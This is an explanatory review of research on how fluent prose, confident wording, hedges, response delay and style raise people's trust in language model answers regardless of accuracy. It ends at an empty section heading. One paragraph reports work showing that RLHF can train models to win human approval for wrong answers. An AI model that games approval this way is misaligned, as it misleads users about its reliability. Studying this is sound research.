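# How fluency, confidence and conversational style raise trust in language models

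## What it means for style to raise trust independently of accuracy

People often ask language models questions they could not answer themselves, and then have to judge the reply largely by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment that included a physics question. A 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart, and the two stick together. Right after the collision, do the carts have the same velocity, kinetic energy, mass or momentum? GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, option A. The researchers had the model word its reply in nine ways, including "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

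Both replies give the same correct answer. Yet across the several hundred questions in the experiment, readers gave a clearly higher probability that the model was right when the reply expressed certainty. This wording was not evidence of accuracy, because the researchers requested every wording regardless of the answer's quality. Readers would have had good reason to rely on it if the model had written "I am sure" only when it was likely to be right.

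Wording of this kind is a style cue, meaning a feature of how an answer is phrased, laid out or delivered that can change while its factual content stays the same. Other style cues include length, headings, a friendly tone, the speed at which text appears, and fluent prose, which can feel truer because it is easy to read. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that such features can lead users to mistake polish for reliability. For each cue, one can ask how much it changes trust when accuracy stays fixed, and whether it ever conveys anything true.

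### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is the belief that one can depend on a system's answers, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting an answer, acting on it, or not checking it. Trust can lead to reliance, but Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Someone short of time may use an answer she only half believes, while someone who trusts the system may still check its answer because a mistake would have serious consequences.

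A cue can change how people rate a chatbot without clearly changing how they use it. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people were assigned to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for a chatbot's replies to begin. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful, but the delay did not clearly change how people prompted the chatbot or copied from it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and argues that trust ratings cannot replace measures of what people do.

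Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a right one. A rise in trust is not in itself an error, because people who often reject good advice would do better with more trust, and such people are common. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgment, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong.

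Researchers count overreliance differently. The traditional count includes cases where a person picks a wrong answer, then gets wrong advice, and stays wrong. A newer count, in use since 2023, excludes these cases because the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each. The newer count requires people to give an answer before they see the advice, but people who ask a chatbot something often don't have one.

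### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right. If someone puts 70% on each of a hundred answers and 70 turn out right, her calibration is perfect. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is the average confidence in the bin, and accₘ is the share of its answers that are right. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and zero is a perfect score. The formula ignores the direction of the gap, so a reader who goes from 10 points underconfident to 10 points overconfident keeps the same ECE.

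Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with the area under the curve (AUC):

AUC = (1 / (N₊ × N₋)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Cᵢ > Cⱼ)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, Cᵢ is the confidence in right answer i, and Cⱼ is the confidence in wrong answer j. I is 1 when the right answer got the higher confidence, 0 when the wrong answer did, and conventionally 0.5 when they tie. AUC is therefore the chance that the person was more confident in a randomly drawn right answer than in a randomly drawn wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer got higher confidence than every wrong one.

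A person can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. Someone told that an assistant is right 80% of the time may put 80% confidence in every answer, which gives an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached an AUC of only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers, which users do not normally see, reached 0.75 to 0.78.

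Some experiments convert people's confidence in an answer into a judgment that it is right or wrong. The false positive rate is then the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right. For example, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, let people choose a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% and counted anything above 50% as a judgment that the answer was right. They studied how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects this rate. In RLHF, developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly. Because people may approve of wrong answers, training can increase approval without improving accuracy.

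### When more acceptance helps and when it hurts

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and users accept 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Its developer then gives it a more polished style and changes nothing else, and users now accept 90% of both.

| | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
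| False positive rate | 70% | 90% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 80% | 80% |
| AUC of the choice to accept or reject | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Users now accept four more wrong answers and sixteen more right ones, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether they are better off depends on what they do with the answers they reject.

Suppose that when users reject the assistant's answer, they answer the question themselves and are right a fraction h of the time, whether or not the assistant was right. Polish leads them to accept 20 more answers, 16 of which are right. On their own, they would have got 20h of those questions right, so the total number of right answers changes by 16 − 20h. At h = 0.5, the total rises from 71 to 77. At h = 0.9, it falls from 83 to 81. The total stays the same when h = 0.8, the assistant's accuracy. With a weaker assistant that is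 right on 40 questions and users who are right 60% of the time, the same polish lowers the total from 46 to 42.

Yes-or-no questions are a special case, because rejecting the model's answer means choosing the opposite one. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person with no discrimination who accepts a share A of the answers from a model with accuracy p can then expect to be right on this share:

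A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

In the example, final accuracy rises from 62% to 74%. As long as the model beats chance, final accuracy grows with every extra answer accepted, but it never exceeds p. If an experiment's only reported result is better final accuracy, it may therefore have found only greater compliance.

The value of polish also depends on how much harm mistakes do. If users who reject an answer do nothing, and accepting a wrong answer does c times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the net benefit of the polish is 16 − 4c, measured in accepted right answers. The polish does more harm than good when c is above 4, which could easily be true of a wrong drug dose but not of a poor film recommendation.

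There is some evidence that lay users facing hard questions do worse by relying on their own judgment than by accepting the model's answer. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, both weak by current standards, and most participants were not experts in the subjects. A specialist who overrides a chatbot in her own field may well do better than the chatbot.

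Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a general way to separate how often people follow a model from how well they choose the occasions. They compare three scores, all measured in whatever payoff the task has:

- R, the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's own judgment and the AI's and always takes the better bet
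- Rᵐ, the score of an ideal decision-maker who must side with the AI exactly as often as the real person does when the two disagree
- B, the real person's score

R − Rᵐ is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues developed the method because the usual labels, overreliance and underreliance, can contradict each other. In many experiments people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet in some of those experiments most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which counts as overreliance under the usual definition. Both can happen when people are poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a cue that raises acceptance of every answer equally doesn't make them better at it.

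Real style cues may not raise trust in every answer equally. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment with a warm-toned chatbot in which warmth was associated with more agreement with both right and wrong answers, but the effect was statistically significant only for wrong ones. This doesn't establish that the two effects differ, since the smaller one may be harder to detect. If the polish in the example affected only wrong answers, users would accept 56 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were right would drop from 80% to 76%, and AUC would fall to 0.4, which is worse than chance.

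### How experiments isolate style

The most direct way to test whether style raises trust independently of accuracy is to present the same content in different wordings. Steyvers and colleagues showed each participant 40 questions, each in only one wording, and balanced the wordings so that every question appeared about equally often in each. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore cannot explain the result. But the rewording often changed the content, because GPT-3.5 added reasons for doubt when the researchers told it to sound unsure. In a long, unsure reply about two carts stuck together, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible. A reader who rates that reply lower may be reacting to the bad argument rather than the tone.

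Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for reward models in *RATE*, though it applies equally to human readers. They had GPT-4o rewrite texts to change one attribute, such as turning negative film reviews positive, and found that it nearly always corrected typos as well. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. To avoid this, they had the model rewrite the positive version as a negative one and compared the two rewrites, both of which have clean spelling. This works if the unwanted changes are about the same in both directions. It would not solve the problem in the carts example, where the model adds arguments for doubt only when told to sound unsure.

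Delivery experiments vary how text reaches the reader without changing the wording. Tan and colleagues changed only the wait before the first word, after which text appeared at the same rate for everyone. But participants wrote their own prompts to a live model, so they did not all read the same text, and the comparison depends on random assignment to even out the differences. A fixed script would avoid that but make the conversation less natural. The tasks were also open-ended, such as writing a slogan or advising a distracted coworker. Because these tasks had no right answers, the ratings show that delay changes perceived quality but not whether it makes people accept errors.

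Regression is the usual choice when researchers have large records and cannot assign styles at random. Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Its standard analysis gives each model a strength score, β, and estimates the chance that model A beats model B from the difference between their scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a term for style:

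P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ × z)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, z is the difference in a style feature between the two answers, and γ is the feature's weight, estimated from the votes. For length, z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens (word pieces) count for much more between two short answers than between two long ones. If voters favour long answers, γ accounts for that preference, so it distorts the strength scores less.

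The regression can fully separate the effects of style and substance only if length is unrelated to quality. Li and colleagues point out that an answer that works through a reasoning problem step by step is longer and may also be better. The regression can then attribute to style a preference that was due to substance. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), a follow-up on the emotional tone of answers, gives the same warning. Votes also record which answer people preferred, which is not quite the same as which one they believed.

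Records of ordinary conversations come closer to measuring reliance. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) paired 489,283 chatbot answers with the user's next message. Where an answer made a checkable claim, they classified the user's message as accepting, checking or challenging it. They related these reactions to cues in the answer, such as expressions of uncertainty, while adjusting for topic, answer length and model. The data are far larger in scale and more realistic than those of any laboratory study. But the logs don't record whether the answer was right, what the user privately believed, or whether the user looked it up elsewhere before replying.

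## Fluent prose and the feeling that a statement is true

Processing fluency is the felt ease of reading or understanding something. Psychologists studied its effect on belief for decades before chatbots existed, mostly with trivia statements and short texts. In their explanation, a reader finds a statement easy to process, perhaps because the print is clear, the wording is simple or she has come across the statement before. She notices the ease but not its cause, so she attributes it to the statement itself and judges the statement more likely to be true, or its author more able. This fluency heuristic misleads her when the ease comes from something unrelated to truth, such as dark ink.

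### Legibility, repetition and wording

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level, and the easier ones significantly more often than chance. A statement's colour has no bearing on whether it is true, so ease of reading itself seems to have made the difference. The effect was small, at 13% of a standard deviation (d = 0.13).

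Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read statements displayed in high contrast faster than those in low contrast, but did not judge them any truer. After combining their results with earlier ones, they concluded that the effect of contrast on judged truth may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

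Repetition has a larger and better documented effect, the illusory truth effect. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes the classic experiment from 1977. People rated the truth of forty statements, some of them false ("The People's Republic of China was founded in 1947"). In a later session they rated forty statements, half of them repeats, and gave the repeats higher ratings. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at g = 0.37 (g is similar in meaning to d), after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects.

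We can't conclude from these two numbers that familiarity matters more than legibility. A reviewer notes in the meta-analysis's published *Peer Review File* that this comparison would require colour changes and repetitions that make statements feel equally easy to process. Repetition may also work partly through something other than ease. Ye and colleagues describe a theory that a second exposure strengthens the links between a statement's ideas in memory, and that people take the resulting coherence as a sign of truth. To the extent that this is right, repetition is a poor guide to the effect of fluent prose, because a chatbot's answer is often new to its reader.

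Experiments on wording apply more directly to chatbots. In one that Reber and Unkelbach cite, people judged sayings truer when they rhymed. For example, they judged "Birds of a feather flock together" truer than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly."

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested whether long words make a writer seem clever. Of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. In five experiments, Oppenheimer gave Stanford students easier or harder versions of short texts. In the first, students decided whether to admit the writer to graduate school, and Oppenheimer combined each decision with the student's confidence in it to give a score from −7 to 7. The other rows of the table show ratings of the author's intelligence from 1 to 7.

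| Text | What made one version harder | Students | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission essays | Longest synonym for each noun, verb and adjective | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Descartes, author named | More complex translation | 39 in all | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, author not named | More complex translation | (same 39) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract | Original long words, compared with shorter synonyms | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
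| Admission essay | Hard-to-read italic font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Admission essay | Printer low on toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

In every experiment except the one with low toner, readers thought less of an author when the text was harder to read. Crude use of a thesaurus might have made the admission essays worse, but the sociology abstract got better ratings after Oppenheimer used a thesaurus to shorten its words, and the font experiment changed no words. With low toner, readers could see why the page was hard to read, and Oppenheimer suggests that they overcorrected for it. This fits the idea that readers hold difficulty against an author only when they don't attribute it to something else.

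The statistics are weaker than the consistent pattern suggests. On conventional two-sided tests, Oppenheimer's reported figures give p-values of about 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10 for the first four experiments, and the toner experiment was very small. The students also rated the author rather than the truth of the text, and someone can think a writer intelligent but still doubt a particular claim.

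### When ease is a reasonable cue

Reber and Unkelbach argue that people are usually justified in relying on fluency. Their standard is that a way of forming beliefs should produce true ones more often than chance. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a fluent statement is true is:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Among statements a person has encountered before, if encountering a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false, then P(fluent | true) equals P(fluent | false). These terms cancel in Bayes' rule, so the probability that a fluent statement is true is P(true), the share of encountered statements that are true. If this share is above one half, a fluent statement is more likely to be true than false.

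Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think that statements that are easier to process are more likely to be true. Speakers usually say what they believe. A pyramid has one true height and countless false ones, so people should hear the true figure more often than any particular false one. True statements also fit together, and people process coherent material more easily. In an experiment they use as a starting point, students judged about 60% of repeated statements to be true. If 90% of those statements are true, the students' judgments will be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. If only 40% are true, they will be right 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

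If a language model writes every answer equally well, the two conditional probabilities still cancel, and P(true) becomes the model's accuracy. The argument then holds in one sense, because a fluent answer from a model that is usually right is probably true. But fluency doesn't help readers tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, because both read alike.

A reader who learned from human writers how well fluency predicts truth may also end up with the wrong level of confidence in a model. Suppose that 70% of the answers she gets from people are true, and that 80% of the true answers are fluent but only 40% of the false ones are, because people write more clearly about what they understand. A fluent answer from a person is then true 82% of the time. If she is also 82% confident in the answers of a model that is always fluent, she will be overconfident by 12 points if the model is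 right 70% of the time and underconfident by 13 points if it is right 95% of the time.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) similarly describes a "fluency trap," in which readers still trust fluent text as if it took effort to produce, although models now produce it easily whether or not it is true. Models can also make a text easier or harder to read on request. In *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, Trott and Rivière (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo do this, and the judgments of 59 people broadly confirmed that it could. Making text easier to read may sometimes reduce its accuracy. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) raises the possibility that more readable AI translations keep less of the source.

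People can learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements of known truth, using text colour to make the false ones easy to read and the true ones hard. Afterwards they were more likely to believe hard-to-read statements, and the reversal carried over when ease came from repetition instead of colour. Chatbot users might likewise learn to discount good prose. But the training used statements whose truth was clear, such as "A day has 24 hours," while people who ask a chatbot a question may never find out whether the answer was right.

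### Hard-to-read text and careful reasoning

While ease may encourage belief, *Overcoming Intuition* (Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) concluded from four experiments that difficulty encourages scrutiny. In the best known, 40 Princeton students took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5. Students solved an average of 1.90 problems when the test was in a normal font and 2.45 when it was in a hard-to-read one.

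Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,300 people. On average, people solved 1.43 problems in the normal font and 1.42 in the hard-to-read one. The original difference came from a single problem, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard-to-read font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved that problem, so the original students with the normal font had probably done unusually badly by chance. Hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53, but didn't make them more accurate.

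Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts among people who scored high on other tests of ability. Alter and Oppenheimer had suggested that a benefit limited to such people could explain the failed replications. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) found no benefit either, whatever people's skill with numbers. Hard-to-read fonts may still help people remember what they read, and Meyer and colleagues thought the evidence for this was better.

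The original claim still appears in advice about AI products. *The study that just won't die* (Collins, 2025) quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends harder-to-read fonts in AI transcription tools so that people catch more errors. The article links to a 2009 review by Alter and Oppenheimer on fluency and judgment, but Collins points out that the review does not say hard fonts improve accuracy or error correction.

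Researchers also ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, to see whether they notice that it should be Noah. This task is closer to checking a transcript than solving a maths puzzle is. An earlier experiment had found that a hard-to-read font helped people notice the error, but Meyer and Frederick could not replicate that result either. Designers therefore have little reason to expect that making a chatbot's answers harder to read will help users spot mistakes.

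### Fluency in chatbot answers

The claim that fluent prose raises trust in chatbots is largely inferred from this older research. Many experiments compare model text with human text, or right answers with wrong ones, instead of adding typos or clumsy phrasing to the same answer, so the texts differ in more than fluency.

*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) reports a survey in which 606 people rated texts by humans or a language model, presented in the style of ChatGPT or Wikipedia, or as plain text. They found the model's texts clearer and more engaging, but no more competent or trustworthy. Other differences between the texts could have cancelled out a benefit from clarity. Still, a large effect of fluency on trust would probably have shown up here.

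Model text is not always easier to read than human text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the human-written text of a pair more readable only about 30% of the time. But in *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), the model's articles scored as more complex and harder to read than the human ones.

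People struggle to tell correct chatbot answers from incorrect ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which covered gardening, maths and medicine, participants gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. The 81 participants in *Beyond "Made with AI"* did not reliably distinguish fluent false text from true text. Both results could be because the true and false text were equally fluent, or because participants knew too little about the subjects. To find out which, researchers would need to test less fluent versions of the same false statements.

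*Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) provides more direct but less controlled evidence. The researchers observed and interviewed people who were using chatbots for help with software. Most followed the instructions uncritically, and one kept trusting ChatGPT after it recommended a "Zigzag" menu option that did not exist. The researchers attribute this trust to coherent answers in plain English. But they did not vary the prose, and people who need help with software may follow clumsily written instructions too.

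Plain English may not always be the most convincing style. *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people could tell doctors' advice from laypeople's and took longer words as a sign of expertise. This need not contradict Oppenheimer, who tested needlessly long words and suggested that experts may find their own jargon easy to read. A chatbot's technical vocabulary might therefore impress some readers and put off others.

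In their experiments on specific detail, Bower and colleagues had 100 people describe pictures and answer trivia questions on the same subjects. Another 160 people read pairs of descriptions and guessed which writer had done better on the trivia. With only one description from each writer, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Readers who knew little about a subject judged writers by the number of specific statements, whether true or false, while those who knew more held false statements against the writer. For example, one participant described a photo as "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park." The description contains two specific statements, but a reader who knows that Michael Crichton wrote *Jurassic Park* has reason to mark the writer down for the second.

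Specific detail is strictly content rather than style, but it raises the same problem as fluency. Detail is a useful sign of knowledge in people because those who know little about a subject have few details to offer, whereas a language model can produce plenty of false detail. *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, cites Bower and colleagues to support the claim that non-experts may have difficulty spotting language models' errors. The claim plausibly extends their results, but all the writers in their experiments were human.

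## Assertive tone and expressed certainty

In linguistics, an epistemic marker is a phrase that states how sure the speaker is. A hedge such as "I think" or "it could be" weakens a claim, and a strengthener such as "undoubtedly" or "I'm certain" reinforces it. A plain statement, such as "The capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott," contains neither.

A phrase like "I'm certain" has a literal meaning, unlike a clear font. Someone who says it is telling her listener how likely she is to be right.

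### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who had each given probabilities that individual stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities were moderate and fairly well calibrated, while the other's were too extreme. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the advisers' confidence affected how much the students thought each one knew and how often each had been right. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for people's assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

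Confidence can also make a speaker less credible once an error comes to light, as Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. They found a witness more credible when she was absolutely sure than when she admitted doubt, but this reversed if the transcript showed that she had got the time of a theft wrong. In the second, 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one. After learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they switched to the unconfident one.

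The second experiment is more informative because the errors had nothing to do with the accident. People seem to have taken them as evidence of how far to trust each witness's confidence. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that listeners assume confidence indicates accuracy until they get evidence of how well the two match in a particular speaker.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how far this correction depends on feedback. In their second experiment, 377 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs. A fictional adviser then suggested a ten-pound range, with either high confidence (around 95%) or low confidence (around 30%), and participants could revise their estimates. Some advisers were right about all five photographs and others wrong about all five, and confident advisers were no more likely to be right. The researchers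 measured persuasion as the distance a person moved, divided by the distance to the advice:

persuasion = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 scores 0.75. The table shows the average scores.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | People | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Statistically significant? |
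|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 120 | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| None | 131 | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Available for a price | 126 | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |

Without feedback, people found confident advisers more credible and more persuasive than unconfident ones, whether the advisers were right or wrong. With free feedback, they gave confident advisers who were wrong a credibility rating of only 2.39 out of 5, compared with 2.98 for unconfident advisers who were just as wrong. When feedback cost one lottery ticket per photograph and a good estimate could earn at most two, 35% of people with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident adviser. Confidence therefore made people more likely to follow the advice and less likely to buy feedback that could have shown it was wrong.

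Chatbot users rarely learn immediately and without effort whether an answer is right. A programmer soon notices when code doesn't run, but someone who asks about a drug interaction has to take the time to look the answer up elsewhere. Someone who does discover an error must also remember how sure the model sounded, perhaps weeks and many unrelated answers later.

### Reliance on strengtheners, hedges and plain statements

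Some experiments test how people respond to epistemic markers, or expressions of certainty and doubt, when they have little else to judge an answer by. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) collected common markers from nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They then had 25 people play a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. Players saw each question and only the beginning of an AI agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of answers that began with an expression of certainty, but only about 10% of those that began with a hedge.

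Players also relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time. This may matter more in practice, because only about 5% of the models' answers contained any marker unless the prompt encouraged one. If readers treat plain statements as confident, a model can sound sure without saying that it is certain. Models still seem to hedge little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 research in which models tended to answer decisively rather than express uncertainty.

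The gap of about 80 percentage points between hedges and strengtheners probably overstates the effect of wording in ordinary use. The players were unlikely to know the capitals and couldn't see the answer, so they had little besides the wording to judge by. Real users can also consider whether an answer makes sense.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the effect of feedback in three more versions of the game, each with 25 new players. Players saw 50 complete answers and learned after each decision whether the answer was right. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up.

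In the first version, the agent used strengtheners only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones. Players learned this within about 20 questions and made the right choice 97% of the time overall. In the overconfident version, the agent used strengtheners for five wrong answers in the first 20 questions, and after that its wording matched its accuracy. Players made the right choice 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% later. In the underconfident version, the agent hedged five right answers early on. Players made the right choice 66% of the time at first and 98% later.

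Zhou and colleagues conclude that early overconfidence does lasting harm. This agrees with the courtroom experiments, in which a confident error did more damage than an unconfident one. However, some of the lasting caution was reasonable, because players could not know that the confident errors had stopped. The recovery in all three versions may also look better than it would among ordinary users, because the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of players to exclude people who were not trying.

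The researchers also say that players relied too much on the overconfident agent, accepting 81% of its early confident answers when only 66% were right. Under the game's scoring, though, accepting a confident answer earned 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, while looking it up earned zero. A player who could judge only by the wording would have done best by accepting every confident answer. The same behaviour would be reckless if a wrong answer lost ten times as many points as a right one earned.

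How people interpret a marker also depends on how the model usually talks. In a follow-up, *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played the game with two agents. One alternated between strengtheners (like "I'm certain") and moderate phrases (like "I'm pretty sure it's..."), and the other between moderate phrases and hedges (like "maybe"). Players relied on the moderate phrases about five points more often when they came from the agent that otherwise hedged, since for that agent they expressed more confidence than usual.

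This is a problem for attempts to give each phrase a fixed probability. People could rely differently on two models even if both used "I'm pretty sure" for answers that are right 70% of the time. Reliance also varied by subject in another *Rel-A.I.* experiment, where players relied on moderate phrases 58.5% of the time for college mathematics but 49.6% for law.

Hedging also made players think less of the agent. They rated the usually unsure agent's competence at 2.45 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for the confident one, and only 40% were willing to work with the unsure agent again, compared with 74% for the confident one. The players never saw either agent's answers, so they weren't basing these ratings on accuracy.

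### Hedged answers to medical questions

People in the trivia games could not look anything up before deciding. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran a more realistic experiment with 404 people in the United States, who could use any source they liked. The participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer. Three of the four groups also saw answers, with links to sources, that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. The AI's answer was right for four questions and wrong for the other four.

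One group saw the answers without hedges. For the other two groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers and left the rest of the wording unchanged. One of these groups saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems like...") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
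|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Right when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Compared with unhedged answers, answers with first-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy by about nine points, mostly on questions that the AI got wrong. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no clue about which answers were wrong, but they probably helped by prompting people to check. People in the group with first-person hedges reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

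The AI was also unusually unreliable. It was right half the time, while people without it were right 74% of the time, mostly after searching the web, so anything that made people rely on the AI less and search more was likely to improve their accuracy. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, random hedges could easily have lowered accuracy.

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, because impersonal hedges had no significant effect on agreement or accuracy compared with no hedges. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, and comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group gives the opposite ranking. Impersonal hedges significantly reduced agreement, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the reduction from 79.5% to 73.4% with first-person hedges was not significant.

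The two comparisons can both be right if hedges on some answers affect how people read the unhedged ones. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with unhedged answers slightly more than people who saw no hedges (84.7% compared with 80.9%). They may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that the system was sure. First-person hedges may instead have made people doubt the whole system. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people who saw first-person hedges got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for people who saw impersonal ones.

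Participants' written comments afterwards fit this reading. Of those who saw "I'm not sure" and similar phrases, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The second group more often blamed hard questions or conflicting sources. However, the groups had only 92 and 94 people, and the analysis that separates right from wrong answers was exploratory, so this explanation needs a separate test.

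People without the AI still did much better on the questions it got wrong than any group that saw its answers. People who saw answers without hedges reported searching the internet for only 19% of questions, compared with 93% for people without the AI. Many said they had read the linked sources, but click records suggest that fewer opened them. Participants had to make the effort to check the answers themselves, whereas those in the experiments by Sah and colleagues were given feedback that counted against confident advisers.

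### Other languages and newer models

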